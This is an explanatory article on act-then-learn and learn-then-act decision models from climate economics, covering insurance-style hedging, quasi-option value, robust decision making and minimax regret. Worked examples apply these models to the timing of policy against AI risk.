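# Act-then-learn and learn-then-act: climate economics models of early action and delay, applied to AI risk

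## Deciding before or after the uncertainty is resolved

Act-then-learn and learn-then-act are terms from climate economics for whether a decision comes before or after the information that bears on it. In an act-then-learn problem, someone makes a first decision under uncertainty, then learns more and uses it in later decisions. In a learn-then-act problem, the information comes before any decision. Alan Manne and Richard Richels brought the terms into the economics of global warming in the early 1990s. Economists have since used them to ask how far a society should cut greenhouse gas emissions before it knows how much damage warming will do. Since 2023, economists and policy writers have similarly asked how much to spend or give up to guard against a danger from artificial intelligence (AI) that may be enormous or may never appear.

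The order matters because the climate has two properties, which Parson and Karwat (2011) call inertia and uncertainty in *Sequential Climate Change Policy*. Emission cuts take decades to show up in temperatures. A planner facing only this inertia could set the whole schedule of cuts today and never revisit it, while one facing only uncertainty could respond to conditions as they arose, with no need to prepare. Because both are present, a society has to start cutting emissions before the uncertainty is resolved and expect to revise its plans. AI policy also has lags. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gives the example of a legislature that starts work only after a model crosses a danger threshold and then needs another 24 months to pass a law.

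### Three decision trees

Decision analysts draw a problem of this kind as a tree, with time running from left to right. A square marks a choice, and a circle marks a point where an uncertain outcome becomes known. They solve the tree from right to left, averaging the costs at each circle by their probabilities and choosing the branch with the lowest average cost at each square. *Value of Imperfect Information* (2026), a lecture from the university course CEVE 421/521, uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it costs 5 whatever the weather, going without it costs 50 if it rains, and the chance of rain is 0.3. Someone who must decide before knowing whether it will rain should carry it, at a cost of 5, since going without costs 15 on average. Someone with a perfect forecast carries it only on wet days, which reduces the average cost to 1.50, so the forecast is worth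 3.50.

Climate policy needs at least one more square, because a government chooses today and chooses again later. With two possible worlds, one of high damage and one of low damage, the circle can then stand in three places:

```
□ = somebody chooses      ○ = the true state comes to light

Learn-then-act
  ○─┬─ high damage ── □ first choice ── □ second choice
    └─ low damage ─── □ first choice ── □ second choice

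Act-then-learn
  □ first choice ── ○─┬─ high damage ── □ second choice
                      └─ low damage ─── □ second choice

Never-learn
  □ first choice ── □ second choice ── ○─┬─ high damage


└─ low damage
```

(Every square branches again, into strong and weak action, which the drawing leaves out.)

In the learn-then-act tree, the planner chooses the best plan for each world separately. In the act-then-learn tree, the planner must make the same first choice for both worlds and can vary only the second. In the never-learn tree, no information arrives in time to be useful, so the planner bases both choices on the average of the two worlds. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* (Ha-Duong, 1998) orders the three cases by when the uncertainty ends: today, in some future year (2020 in that model), or never.

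If the available actions stay the same, then on average learn-then-act does at least as well as act-then-learn, and act-then-learn does at least as well as never-learn, because a decision maker can always ignore information.

Real climate policy looks most like the middle tree. The United Nations' climate panel, IPCC (2007), adopted Manne and Richels's phrase for it, "act, then learn, and then act again". The IPCC also called its own version of the tree a caricature, because real decisions overlap and have no fixed dates. The circle also slightly overstates what science can do, since new knowledge can leave people less certain than before, as the IPCC warned in the same assessment.

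### Two meanings of "learn-then-act"

In the original models, learn-then-act is a benchmark that nobody can follow. In *Climate Policy as Risk Management*, Blanford, Diaz and colleagues (2015) ran a model of the energy system, the economy and the climate with three values for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and three assumptions about how much harm a given warming does. The learn-then-act calculation produces a different emissions path for each of the nine possible worlds, and each path is efficient if its world is the real one. The paths differ so much in the near term that Blanford and colleagues thought it unclear what a policymaker could do with them. Picking the right one would require knowing today what the model's decision makers find out between 2030 and 2090. The act-then-learn calculation gives a single path for the years before decision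 makers learn more. In their run, this path cuts emissions from the start but delays deep cuts until the evidence confirms the worst case.

In public debate, "learn then act" sounds like advice to find out more before doing anything. Economists have usually called this advice by other names. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, calls it the "wait to learn" argument and reports that it was the most common argument in the climate debate of the time. *Uncertainty is the Friend of Delay* (2007), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates the argument with a hundred doors to rooms that are hard to leave. In this example, it makes sense to choose now if the rooms are much alike, but to wait and learn more if they may differ greatly. The post includes the condition that knowledge must be growing faster than the danger, which people who repeat the slogan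 tend to drop.

The argument for waiting also appears in debates about AI. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) attributes to "Silicon Valley libertarians" the view that lawmakers should hold off until the uncertainty is resolved. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would leave the existing regulatory regime alone until "we understand the marginal risk", meaning the risk that AI adds to existing risks.

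Waiting is one branch of the act-then-learn tree, in which the first choice is to do little while the evidence comes in and emissions accumulate or companies deploy new systems. The Regulatory Review likewise calls not acting a decision that shapes where a society goes. In the learn-then-act benchmark, learning first is at least as good as acting first because knowledge is free and arrives before anything has happened. This theorem therefore doesn't support a policy of waiting, although in ordinary English it seems to.

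The operations research term "wait-and-see solution" can also mislead. *Building Conflict Uncertainty into Electricity Planning* (2019) traces the term to Madansky in 1960. It means the average cost across all scenarios when each is solved as though it had been known from the start. This is the perfect-information benchmark again, but the name sounds even more like a recommendation to delay. It is safest to call the calculation the "learn-then-act benchmark" and the policy "waiting".

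### Information, irreversibility and options

The benchmark earns its place because it puts a price on ignorance. The value of information is the improvement in the expected outcome if a decision maker learns something before choosing, an idea that *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) credits to Raiffa and Howard in the 1960s. Let $x$ be the first choice, $\theta$ the unknown state of the world, and $C(x,\theta)$ the total cost once later decisions have responded to $\theta$. Then

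$$\text{value of perfect information} = \min_x E[C(x,\theta)] - E[\min_x C(x,\theta)].$$

The first term is the cost of the best single first choice, averaged over the possible worlds (act-then-learn). The second is the average cost when the first choice can differ from world to world (learn-then-act). Parson and Karwat define the value of the information as the difference between the two terms.

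Choosing too soon is a concern mainly when the choice is irreversible, meaning that it cannot be undone later, or only at a high cost. One form of irreversibility is a sunk cost, which is spending that an investor cannot recover if it proves unnecessary, such as a specialised factory with one possible use. Sunk costs are a reason to wait before investing in emissions cuts. Emissions are irreversible too, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and that is a reason to cut them early.

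The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest to explain how irreversibility affects a decision. The owner can keep the forest or turn it into farmland. The value of the crops is certain, but the value of the forest is not, because it may contain useful genetic material. If the owner keeps the forest for now and it proves valuable, continuing to keep it yields 320 in total, against 140 for converting it at that point. If it proves ordinary, keeping it yields 60 and converting it still yields 140. An owner who waits can therefore keep the forest in the first case and convert it in the second. An owner who clears the land today has no decision left to make when the forest's value becomes known. A standard analysis that compares only "develop now" with "preserve for ever" leaves out the option of waiting and then deciding.

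Quasi-option value is the extra value of a choice that keeps later choices open when more information is coming. Ha-Duong defines it as the value of that information after the choice that keeps options open, minus its value after the alternative. The information is worth nothing once the forest has been cleared, so the quasi-option value of keeping the forest is the full value of the information.

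Writers on investment use a related concept, the real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a costly and hard-to-reverse decision later. Glanemann applies it to climate policy and treats the real option as the opportunity cost of committing now. The two ideas overlap but are not identical, because some reasons to postpone have nothing to do with information. For example, Friedman argues in *Climate* that if Bangladesh grows as China has grown, it will be able to pay for dikes against the rising sea "out of small change". This argument depends on future wealth and would hold even if the sea level in 2100 were already known exactly.

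A hedge is a moderate first step that reduces the loss from being wrong in either direction. The studies that Parson and Karwat review find that when aggressive early cuts would be best in one possible world and almost none in another, the best first choice under uncertainty lies somewhere in between. Once the uncertainty is resolved, policy moves toward the extreme that suits the actual world. In hindsight, a hedge usually looks timid or extravagant, because it is not the best choice for either world.

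### What acting early on AI can mean

Early action has a fairly clear meaning for emissions, but in AI people use the phrase for at least four different things, which differ in cost and in how easy they are to reverse.

Safety research pays for methods to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. The money and researchers' time cannot be recovered, but the research places no restrictions on anyone. Public capacity means officials who understand the technology, laboratories that can test it, and the power to obtain information from companies. Spending on it cannot be recovered either, and much of its value comes from making later decisions faster and better. Binding rules require companies to do certain things or refrain from them. Slower development restrains the technology itself, through limits or pauses on training more capable systems or putting them to use. Its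 main drawback is the loss of whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime.

Most of the argument for waiting concerns the third item. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a policymaker's dilemma in which the main risks are "poorly understood and speculative", so premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could go wrong. This is a fair worry about rules but a weak objection to research. Casado's demand to understand the marginal risk first is, if anything, a reason to fund work on measuring it.

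Binding rules can combine early action with delay. Some AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The Transformer article argues that the law should hold companies to such promises now, as the California bill SB 1047 would have done, but that it is too soon to write the particular promises into statute.

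The meaning of "delay" also depends on what is being delayed. Delaying emission cuts means forgoing a precaution while the harmful activity continues, whereas delaying AI is itself a precaution, with its own downsides, because it holds back a possibly harmful activity. Gans (2024) examines proposals to delay the adoption of AI until its potential harms are properly understood. "Let us wait until we know more" can therefore come from someone who wants no new laws or from someone who wants no new models.

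The downside of precaution also takes a different form. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that precaution prevents inventions, a loss it describes using the scientist Martin Rees's phrase "the hidden cost of saying no". It adds that restraint prevents learning by trial and error. This second objection hardly applies to coal plants, because few people think the world must burn more coal to find out whether warming is harmful. It is a serious objection for AI, and Gans finds that the case for delaying adoption depends on whether regulators can learn about harms without adoption.

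### A worked example

Suppose that dangerous AI arrives with probability 0.1 and would cause a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. A government can run an early program, such as safety research, which costs 2 and removes 80 percent of the loss. Or it can wait to learn whether the danger is real and, only if it is, run a crash program that costs 5 and removes a share $r$ of the loss. It can't do both, and it considers only the expected total of program costs and remaining losses. With time, it learns whether the danger is real, whichever option it chooses.

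The early program leaves a loss of 20 in the dangerous case, so its expected total is $2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 4$. For waiting the expected total is

$$0.1 \times [5 + 100(1-r)].$$

If the crash program works as well as the early one ($r = 0.8$), this comes to 2.5 and waiting is better. If it removes only 30 percent of the loss ($r = 0.3$), this comes to 7.5 and the early program is much better. The two policies are equally good at $r = 0.65$. The value of $r$ depends on many things, including the chance that a warning comes in time and how much researchers can do in a hurry.

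Under learn-then-act, the government knows from the start whether the world is dangerous. It pays nothing if the world is harmless, and otherwise runs the early program and pays 22, which is less than the 25 or 75 (depending on $r$) it would pay with the crash program. The expected total is 2.2. Under never-learn, a government that has skipped the early program must either run the crash program without knowing whether there is danger, paying 5 even if there is none, or do nothing and bear an expected loss of 10.

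| Expected total cost | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-act benchmark | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Act-then-learn, early program | 4 | 4 |
| Act-then-learn, waiting | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Never-learn, early program | 4 | 4 |
| Never-learn, no early program | 7 | 10 |

The value of perfect information is the difference in cost between the best act-then-learn policy and the learn-then-act benchmark, which is 0.3 when $r = 0.8$ and 1.8 when $r = 0.3$. Knowing early is worth more when a late response works badly. Anyone who mistook the benchmark for the cost of waiting would expect waiting to cost 2.2 at $r = 0.3$, when it actually costs 7.5.

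In the table, if no news will ever come, the early program is better by 3 in the first column and by 6 in the second. The prospect of news lowers the cost of waiting by 4.5 in the first column and 2.5 in the second, but doesn't help a government that has already run its program. These reductions are the quasi-option value of waiting. Waiting therefore becomes the better choice in the first column, where the reduction exceeds the early program's lead, while the early program remains better in the second.

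Much of the public quarrel is about the probability, so it is worth letting that vary. With probability $p$ the early program costs $2 + 20p$ and waiting costs $p(105 - 100r)$, so early action pays when

$$p > \frac{2}{85 - 100r}.$$

At $r = 0.3$ the threshold is about 3.6 percent, and at $r = 0.8$ it is 40 percent. Once $r$ reaches 0.83, no probability of danger is high enough to justify the early program. The choice therefore depends on how well a crash program would work as well as on how likely the danger is. A sceptic who puts the probability of danger at 5 percent but expects a crash program to work badly should favor the early program. Someone who puts it at 30 percent and trusts the crash program to work as well as the early one should wait.

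The result also depends on the cost of the early measure, which varies across the four meanings of early action. A cost of 2 might suit a research program. Slower development could cost far more, and in this example a measure with the same 80 percent effect is worse than waiting, even at $r = 0.3$, once it costs more than 5.5. There may also be a cheaper first step than either. Suppose a testing office costs 0.5 and raises the share of the loss that a later crash program removes from 0.3 to 0.8. The expected total is then $0.5 + 2.5 = 3$, compared with 4 for the full early program and 7.5 for waiting unprepared. By funding the office, the government would buy a real option, and it could pay up to 1.5 before the full early program had the lower expected total.

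## Insurance against global warming in the models of the 1990s

The economists who first computed act-then-learn policies for the climate described early emission cuts as an insurance premium. In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) estimated the cost of limiting carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and asked what a society should do before it knows whether it needs a limit. The comparison with insurance is loose, because fire insurance compensates a householder after a fire, while emission cuts reduce the loss and compensate nobody. But like a premium, early cuts can be worth paying for even if the loss will probably never happen.

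### Three possible limits on emissions

Manne and Richels assumed that no one yet knew how strict a limit the world would eventually need. According to Ha-Duong, they gave a 60 percent probability to a future with no limit, and 24 and 16 percent to two cuts of different depth below the 1990 level. They used GLOBAL 2100, their model of the energy economy, to find the best first step under act-then-learn, given those probabilities.

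A stripped-down calculation with the same odds shows where the premium comes from. (All the numbers except the odds are invented.) Suppose the three futures require total cuts of 0, 15 and 30 units over two periods, and that a cut of $x$ units within one period costs $x^2$, so that hurried cuts are disproportionately expensive. For a first-period cut of up to 15 units, the expected cost is

$$x^2 + 0.24\,(15-x)^2 + 0.16\,(30-x)^2.$$

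If there is no limit, the planner stops cutting and the second period adds no cost. The expected cost is lowest at $x = 6$. A planner who knew the future from the start would split the cuts evenly between the two periods, cutting 0, 7.5 or 15 units in the first, so the hedge of 6 is not the best choice in any of the three futures. It still lowers the expected cost to 147.6, compared with 198 for waiting, even though the most likely future needs no cuts. The learn-then-act benchmark has an expected cost of 99, so perfect information is worth 48.6.

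The premium depends heavily on the assumption that faster cuts are disproportionately expensive. If costs rose only in proportion to the size of the cut, a unit cut in the first period would cost the same as one made later, and there would be a 60 percent chance of not needing it, so the best first-period cut would be zero.

Ha-Duong objects that Manne and Richels's method mixes two effects. A planner facing these odds cuts early partly because the average future requires cuts and partly because better information is coming. To separate these effects, Ha-Duong would compare the hedge with the best policy for a planner who knows from the start that the limit will equal the average of the three. In the invented example, the average is 8.4 units, and this planner would cut 4.2 in the first period. The remaining 1.8 units of the hedge come from the chance to learn and stop.

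### Moderate or aggressive cuts in the first decade

*Nature* published a simpler exercise in May 1992, the month the book came out. Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger (1992), in *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change*, compared two first steps for the years 1992 to 2002. The moderate one relied on energy conservation alone, while the aggressive one also began switching to other fuels. After 2002, both policies took the cheapest route to whatever limit on warming then seemed best. For each of four values of climate sensitivity, the three researchers found the warming limit at which the cheaper first step changes from one to the other.

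| Climate sensitivity | The moderate start costs less if the warming limit is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5 °C | 2.9 °C |
| 2.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C | 0.9 °C |

The aggressive start is cheaper for stricter limits, presumably because the rushed cuts after 2002 would cost more than the early fuel switching. Someone who expects a sensitivity of 2.5 °C and would accept 2.5 °C of warming should therefore start moderately, but should start aggressively if the limit is 2 °C or if the sensitivity turns out to be 4.5 °C.

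The table contains no probabilities and doesn't show what a government should do, but two people who disagree can use it to see whether their disagreement matters for the next ten years. Its main weakness is that it includes few options, leaving out both doing nothing and any action other than cutting emissions.

Two of the three researchers soon addressed the second omission. In *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued against making targets and timetables for emissions the center of near-term policy. They proposed using the decade for research into technologies that reduce emissions, institutional reform, and technical aid to developing countries. These measures were meant to make large worldwide cuts easier later if such cuts proved necessary. This is early action with a small sunk cost, and it creates a real option, as the testing office does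 in the earlier example. Present-day proposals to build public capacity for AI have the same design.

### Why a hard ceiling enlarges the hedge

By its Third Assessment Report in 2001, the IPCC was recommending sequential decisions as the most promising approach to climate policy. The IPCC's *Emerging Conclusions with Respect to Policy-relevant Scientific Questions* calls for a portfolio of emission cuts, adaptation and learning over the following decades. The portfolio hedges against both intolerable warming and having to make "painfully drastic" cuts later. The short-term aim is to steer emissions, technology and resource use so that later corrections in either direction stay cheap. This is close to Lempert and Hammitt's reasoning, except that the IPCC also wanted some emission cuts to start in the near term.

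The recommended size of those cuts depended on how the modelers described the danger. IPCC's *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks* presents a 1997 model by Ha-Duong and colleagues, in which the world will have to keep carbon dioxide below 450, 550 or 650 parts per million. The three ceilings are equally likely, and nobody learns which one applies until 2020. The model includes inertia, meaning how slowly the energy system can change. The cheapest policy cuts emissions before 2020, but the IPCC notes that this result assumes a future government will meet the ceiling "at all costs".

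The effect of that assumption is easy to see in symbols. Let $x$ be emissions before the answer arrives, $m$ the least that the world can emit afterwards however hard it tries, and $B$ the total that the strictest ceiling allows. Every acceptable policy must satisfy

$$x + m \le B.$$

When the models don't allow concentrations to exceed the ceiling, a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to stay below 450 parts per million, the strictest ceiling, restricts early emissions exactly as much as a one-in-three chance. In a cost-benefit model, the world may overshoot and suffer finite damage. An early cut is then worth roughly the damage it avoids multiplied by the probability of that damage, so a small probability justifies only a small early cut.

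In the inequality, emission cuts lower $x$, while better technology and institutions lower $m$. The preparation in Lempert and Hammitt's program can therefore replace early cuts only as far as it speeds up the later decline. Research cannot remove carbon dioxide already emitted unless it produces a way of taking it out of the air.

Gary Yohe, an economist who worked on several of these exercises, found both large and small hedges. In *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (1997), he compared two sets of limits on the amount and speed of warming. The stricter set, from a German advisory board, allowed 1.5 °C of further warming, and the looser one 2.5 °C. On a middling emissions path, staying within the looser limits required a carbon tax starting at about $9 a ton, and the stricter limits required one starting at about $40. The discounted costs were $2.25 trillion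 and $17.4 trillion respectively, in 1990 dollars.

Yohe then assumed that the world would not know until about 2020 which limits it would adopt. Aiming for the stricter limits until then was cheapest if the chance of eventually adopting them was above roughly 11 percent. Yohe contrasts this with the finding of an Energy Modeling Forum group that hedging against unlikely disasters added only a small premium to the efficient carbon tax. He attributes most of the difference to the limit on the speed of warming, which starts to bind almost at once.

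Neither kind of model is obviously right. A government that found in 2020 that its ceiling would ruin the economy would probably raise it, so a model that treats the ceiling as fixed overstates the hedge. But a cost-benefit model is only as good as its damage estimates. The IPCC's *Insights into the choice of a short-term hedging strategy* (2007) argues that a ceiling can represent a belief that damage becomes unacceptable beyond some point. A damage curve with a dangerous threshold would express the same belief. On this view, the only serious difference left between the models is discounting, which reduces the weight of distant damage in a cost-benefit model but does not change a ceiling.

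Later work has narrowed the gap from both sides. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) uses asset-pricing methods and finds that the risk of high damage in the distant future justifies stringent near-term cuts, without imposing a ceiling. Neubersch and Held weigh the cost of cuts against the risk of missing a 2 °C target, with a required two-in-three chance of success. They calculate that learning the truth in 2015 instead of 2075 would be worth 0.15 to 0.66 percent of consumption every year and could reduce the expected cost of cutting emissions by about a third.

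### A temperature target chosen in 2035

Yohe returned to the question in 2004 with Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge Against an Uncertain Climate Future*. Their planner sets a policy in 2005 for thirty years. In 2035 the planner learns the climate sensitivity and the right temperature target, and can then change course. The odds came from an estimate that Andronova and Schlesinger had made from the historical record, and the range was much wider than usual:

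| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Half of the probability lies at 2 °C or below, where warming is mild. The highest value, 9 °C, has a 7 percent probability, more than 7 °C and 8 °C combined, presumably because it also represents all higher values.

The three researchers used a version of DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model, and capped the economy's rate of decarbonization at 1.5 percent a year. *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (Yohe 2007) reports their central result, that some temperature targets become impossible to reach if the world does nothing for thirty years. This result depends heavily on the cap, which determines $m$ in the inequality above. If the economy could decarbonize faster after 2035, fewer targets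 would become impossible.

In related runs of the model, Yohe finds that a fixed policy, averaged over the best policies for the nine sensitivities, has an expected net value of $97 billion in 1995 dollars. If the planner can adjust the policy in 2035, the value rises to $118 billion, so the chance to learn and revise is worth about $21 billion. Both policies maximize economic value and let the temperature rise by about 4.5 °C on average. In DICE, even that much warming has only a moderate cost, which helps to explain why cost-benefit hedges are small.

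Yohe then supposed that warming above 3 °C might be intolerable. A plan that fixed the concentration of greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million would cost $1.8 trillion on average and still leave more than a one-in-three chance of passing 3 °C. A plan that targeted temperature instead, and was tightened or relaxed in 2035 once the climate sensitivity was clear, would stay within the limit for every sensitivity at an expected cost of $535 billion. If the planner started on this second plan and learned in 2035 that the 3 °C limit was unnecessary, the expected value would still be $106 billion. The adjustable policy without the early hedge was worth $118 billion, so the hedge would have cost about $12 billion. Keeping the limit within reach is therefore cheap in this model, and most of the expense comes only if the limit proves necessary.

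Uncertainty about whether a policy works is a reason to use less of it, whereas uncertainty about the danger is a reason to do more. Yohe draws on William Brainard, whose 1967 paper influenced how the Federal Reserve thinks about risk. If one unit of a policy has an average effect $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the best amount to use is the best amount under certainty divided by $1 + \sigma^2/\mu^2$. When the standard deviation is as large as the average effect, a planner should use half as much. If several uncertain policies are available, the same mathematics favors using some of each, with a larger share for one that automatically becomes stronger when conditions get worse. This supports the IPCC's portfolio and including the 2035 revision in the plan from the start.

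### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Except in the 1992 table, all of these hedges depend on estimated probabilities. Manne and Richels's 60 percent was based on judgment. The 7 percent for 9 °C came from temperature data, but a different reading of the same data would have changed it. Critics concluded that an expected cost computed from such numbers gives a precise figure for something nobody knows.

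Lempert came to share this view. Working with Schlesinger and others, he helped develop what became known as robust decision making. The analyst runs each candidate policy through a very large number of possible futures, without weighting them, and looks for those in which it does badly. The analyst then repairs the policy, often by adding a signal that will trigger a revision, and tests it again. The analyst considers probabilities only at the end, by working out how likely the bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better.

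Yohe's figures illustrate that last step. The adjustable policy without a hedge is better if the climate sensitivity is 5 °C or less, and the 3 °C hedge is better if it is 6 °C or more. The higher group has a probability of 18 percent in the table above. If the relative odds within each group stay the same, that probability would have to reach about 47 percent before the hedge had the higher expected value. A planner who is unsure whether the probability is 10 or 30 percent can therefore choose the adjustable policy without settling the question.

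Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, prefers a rule that uses no probabilities. The regret of a policy $a$ in a possible world $s$ is its cost there minus the cost of the best policy for that world:

$$R(a,s) = C(a,s) - \min_{a'} C(a',s).$$

The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied it to six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year. They compared doing nothing and the 42 policies that are each best for one combination of model and rate. The rule favored a policy based on a low discount rate, 2 percent, which kept warming below 2 °C under most of the cost and damage assumptions. But the planner commits to a path at the start and never revises it, so the exercise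 deals with disputed probabilities but leaves out the learning that was central to the earlier models.

The two can go together, as the rule also works on Yohe's adjustable policies:

| Policy (billions of 1995 dollars) | Value at 1.5 °C sensitivity | Value at 9 °C sensitivity | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 219 | 97 | 92 |
| Adjusted in 2035 | 25 | 281 | 118 | 30 |
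| 3 °C hedge, then adjusted in 2035 | 0 | 311 | 106 | 25 |

The adjustable policy without a hedge is best by expected value, while the hedged policy is best by minimax regret. The fixed policy is best by neither rule. The minimax regret result depends on which possible worlds are listed. If the list ended at 7 °C, the unhedged policy's largest regret would fall to 14, and that policy would be best by minimax regret too. People who use minimax regret therefore have to agree that 9 °C belongs on the list, though not that its probability is 7 percent.

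Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, recommends the rule as a way to avoid what he calls "dueling certitudes". His examples are two American reports from 2025. One, by the National Academies, describes the harm from warming but omits the cost of cutting emissions. The other, which the Department of Energy commissioned from five scientists skeptical of aggressive climate policy, stresses the cost and plays down the harm. Manski credits the second report with stating when its advice would change. It supports immediate aggressive controls if the climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C, and none if it is below 2 °C. In Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026), he returns to Manne and Richels's comparison and points out that nobody would buy insurance if they could predict the future. On this argument, doubt about the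 climate is a reason to take precautions.

### Disputed odds in the case of AI

Probabilities are harder to estimate for AI. Andronova and Schlesinger could fit their estimate to a long temperature record, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. Any probability in an act-then-learn model of AI risk is therefore closer to an assumption, like Manne and Richels's 60 percent, than to a measurement.

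Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier worked example, an early program costs 2 and a late crash program removes a share $r$ of the loss. If the world is harmless, the early program has a regret of 2. If it is dangerous, waiting has a regret of 3 when $r = 0.8$ and 53 when $r = 0.3$. The rule therefore chooses the early program in both cases, even though waiting had the lower expected cost when $r = 0.8$ and the chance of danger was 10 percent. With only two policies and two possible worlds, minimax regret always makes the same choice as giving each world a probability of one half. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is 1 percent can fairly object that treating it as 50 percent assumes the answer.

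The approach in Hammitt and colleagues' table is more useful here because it only has to identify which beliefs would change the decision. When a crash program would work badly ($r = 0.3$), the threshold for a research program that costs 2 is 3.6 percent, so people whose estimates are 5 and 50 percent can both support it. The threshold rises in proportion to the cost. If slower development has the same effect but costs 11, the threshold is 20 percent and they will disagree. The dispute over the odds therefore matters most for expensive kinds of early action, and much less for research or testing.

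Some people would refuse the calculation because they think an AI catastrophe must be prevented whatever the sacrifice. They are setting a hard ceiling on the danger, so the probability of catastrophe no longer affects the choice of policy, as with the limit of 450 parts per million. Better forecasts will not settle their disagreement with people who weigh costs against benefits, because they disagree about whether any finite sacrifice could be too great. A hard ceiling also cannot be used to choose between policies when every available one, including a pause, leaves some risk.

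## Accumulated harm and sunk costs as opposing irreversibilities

Early emission cuts limit the irreversible buildup of carbon dioxide in the air, but they require spending on new equipment that is also irreversible. In 1974, economists worked out how the prospect of better information should affect an irreversible decision. Their reasoning supports early cuts if emissions are the irreversible step, and delay if the cuts are.

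### The value of leaving a valley alone

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked in 1974 whether to develop a wild area when its future value as wilderness is unknown. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year and named the result the irreversibility effect. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) lists its conditions: the investment is irreversible, its future benefits are uncertain, and people can learn more about them. A decision maker then has a reason to delay even if waiting costs something. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing projects and benefits that rise in proportion to the amount built.

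Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls two contradictory objections from other economists to the idea of irreversibility. One was that everything is irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards, and the other was that nothing is, because enough money and technique can reverse any development. He answers that demolishing a dam leaves behind the sediment and the landslides along the banks, so the valley doesn't return to its earlier state.

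An invented example, similar to the OECD's forest, shows when this reason is strong enough. A dam built today yields 10 in the first period and 60 in the second, while a dam built later yields only the 60. Without a dam, the valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing in the second period, and building the dam would permanently destroy that value.

Building the dam now is worth 70. If the government preserves the valley for now and learns nothing before the second period, it must then choose between a dam worth 60 and a valley worth 50 on average. It would build the dam, for a total of 60, so building now is better by 10. But if the government learns the valley's value before the second choice, it can keep a valuable valley (100) and dam a worthless one (60). Preserving the valley for now is then worth 80 on average, which is 10 more than building now.

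With $d$ for the later value of the dam and $v$ for the unknown value of the valley, the quasi-option value of preserving is

$$Q = E[\max(d,v)] - \max(d,E[v]) = 80 - 60 = 20.$$

The government should preserve the valley for now if $Q$ is larger than the dam's lead without news, which is 10 here. If the dam yielded 35 in the first period instead of 10, its lead would be 35 and the government should build at once. Irreversibility therefore raises the standard a project has to meet but doesn't rule the project out. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses only averages.

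### Waiting to build a factory

Companies face the same problem when they spend money they cannot recover. Suppose a factory costs 100, and next year its value will be 150 or 70, with equal odds. The average is 110, so a firm that invests whenever expected value exceeds cost would build now and expect to gain 10. A firm that waits builds only if the value is 150, so its expected gain is half of 50, or 25. It should wait unless the delay costs more than 15.

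Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in a 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In their standard model the value of the project fluctuates all the time, so there is no date on which the uncertainty ends. A firm facing a sunk cost $I$ should invest only when the project's value reaches

$$V^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\,I,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number greater than 1 that falls as the value becomes more volatile. If the value has no upward or downward trend, the discount rate is $r$ and the annual volatility is $\sigma$, then

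$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + 2r/\sigma^2}.$$

At a discount rate of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, $\gamma$ is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The threshold is about 1.4 times the cost at 10 percent volatility and about 3.7 times at 40 percent.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998; journal version 2000) applies the same factor to pollution control. If a policy has a sunk cost, the harm from pollution must be at least $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$ times the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the policy. The dam was the irreversible investment in the earlier example, so the argument favored preserving the valley. Equipment for cleaning a power plant's exhaust is also an irreversible investment, so the same argument favors letting the pollution continue for a while.

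### Two irreversibilities in one policy

Most environmental policies combine a sunk cost with what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", the lasting harm that the policy avoids. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both. Leaving out the sunk cost biases the analysis toward immediate adoption, while leaving out the sunk benefit biases it against.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, works through an example in which a source emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year and 2 percent of the accumulated stock decays each year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of harm a year. In ten years this figure will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal odds. A policy that permanently ends the emissions costs $2 billion, and the discount rate is 4 percent.

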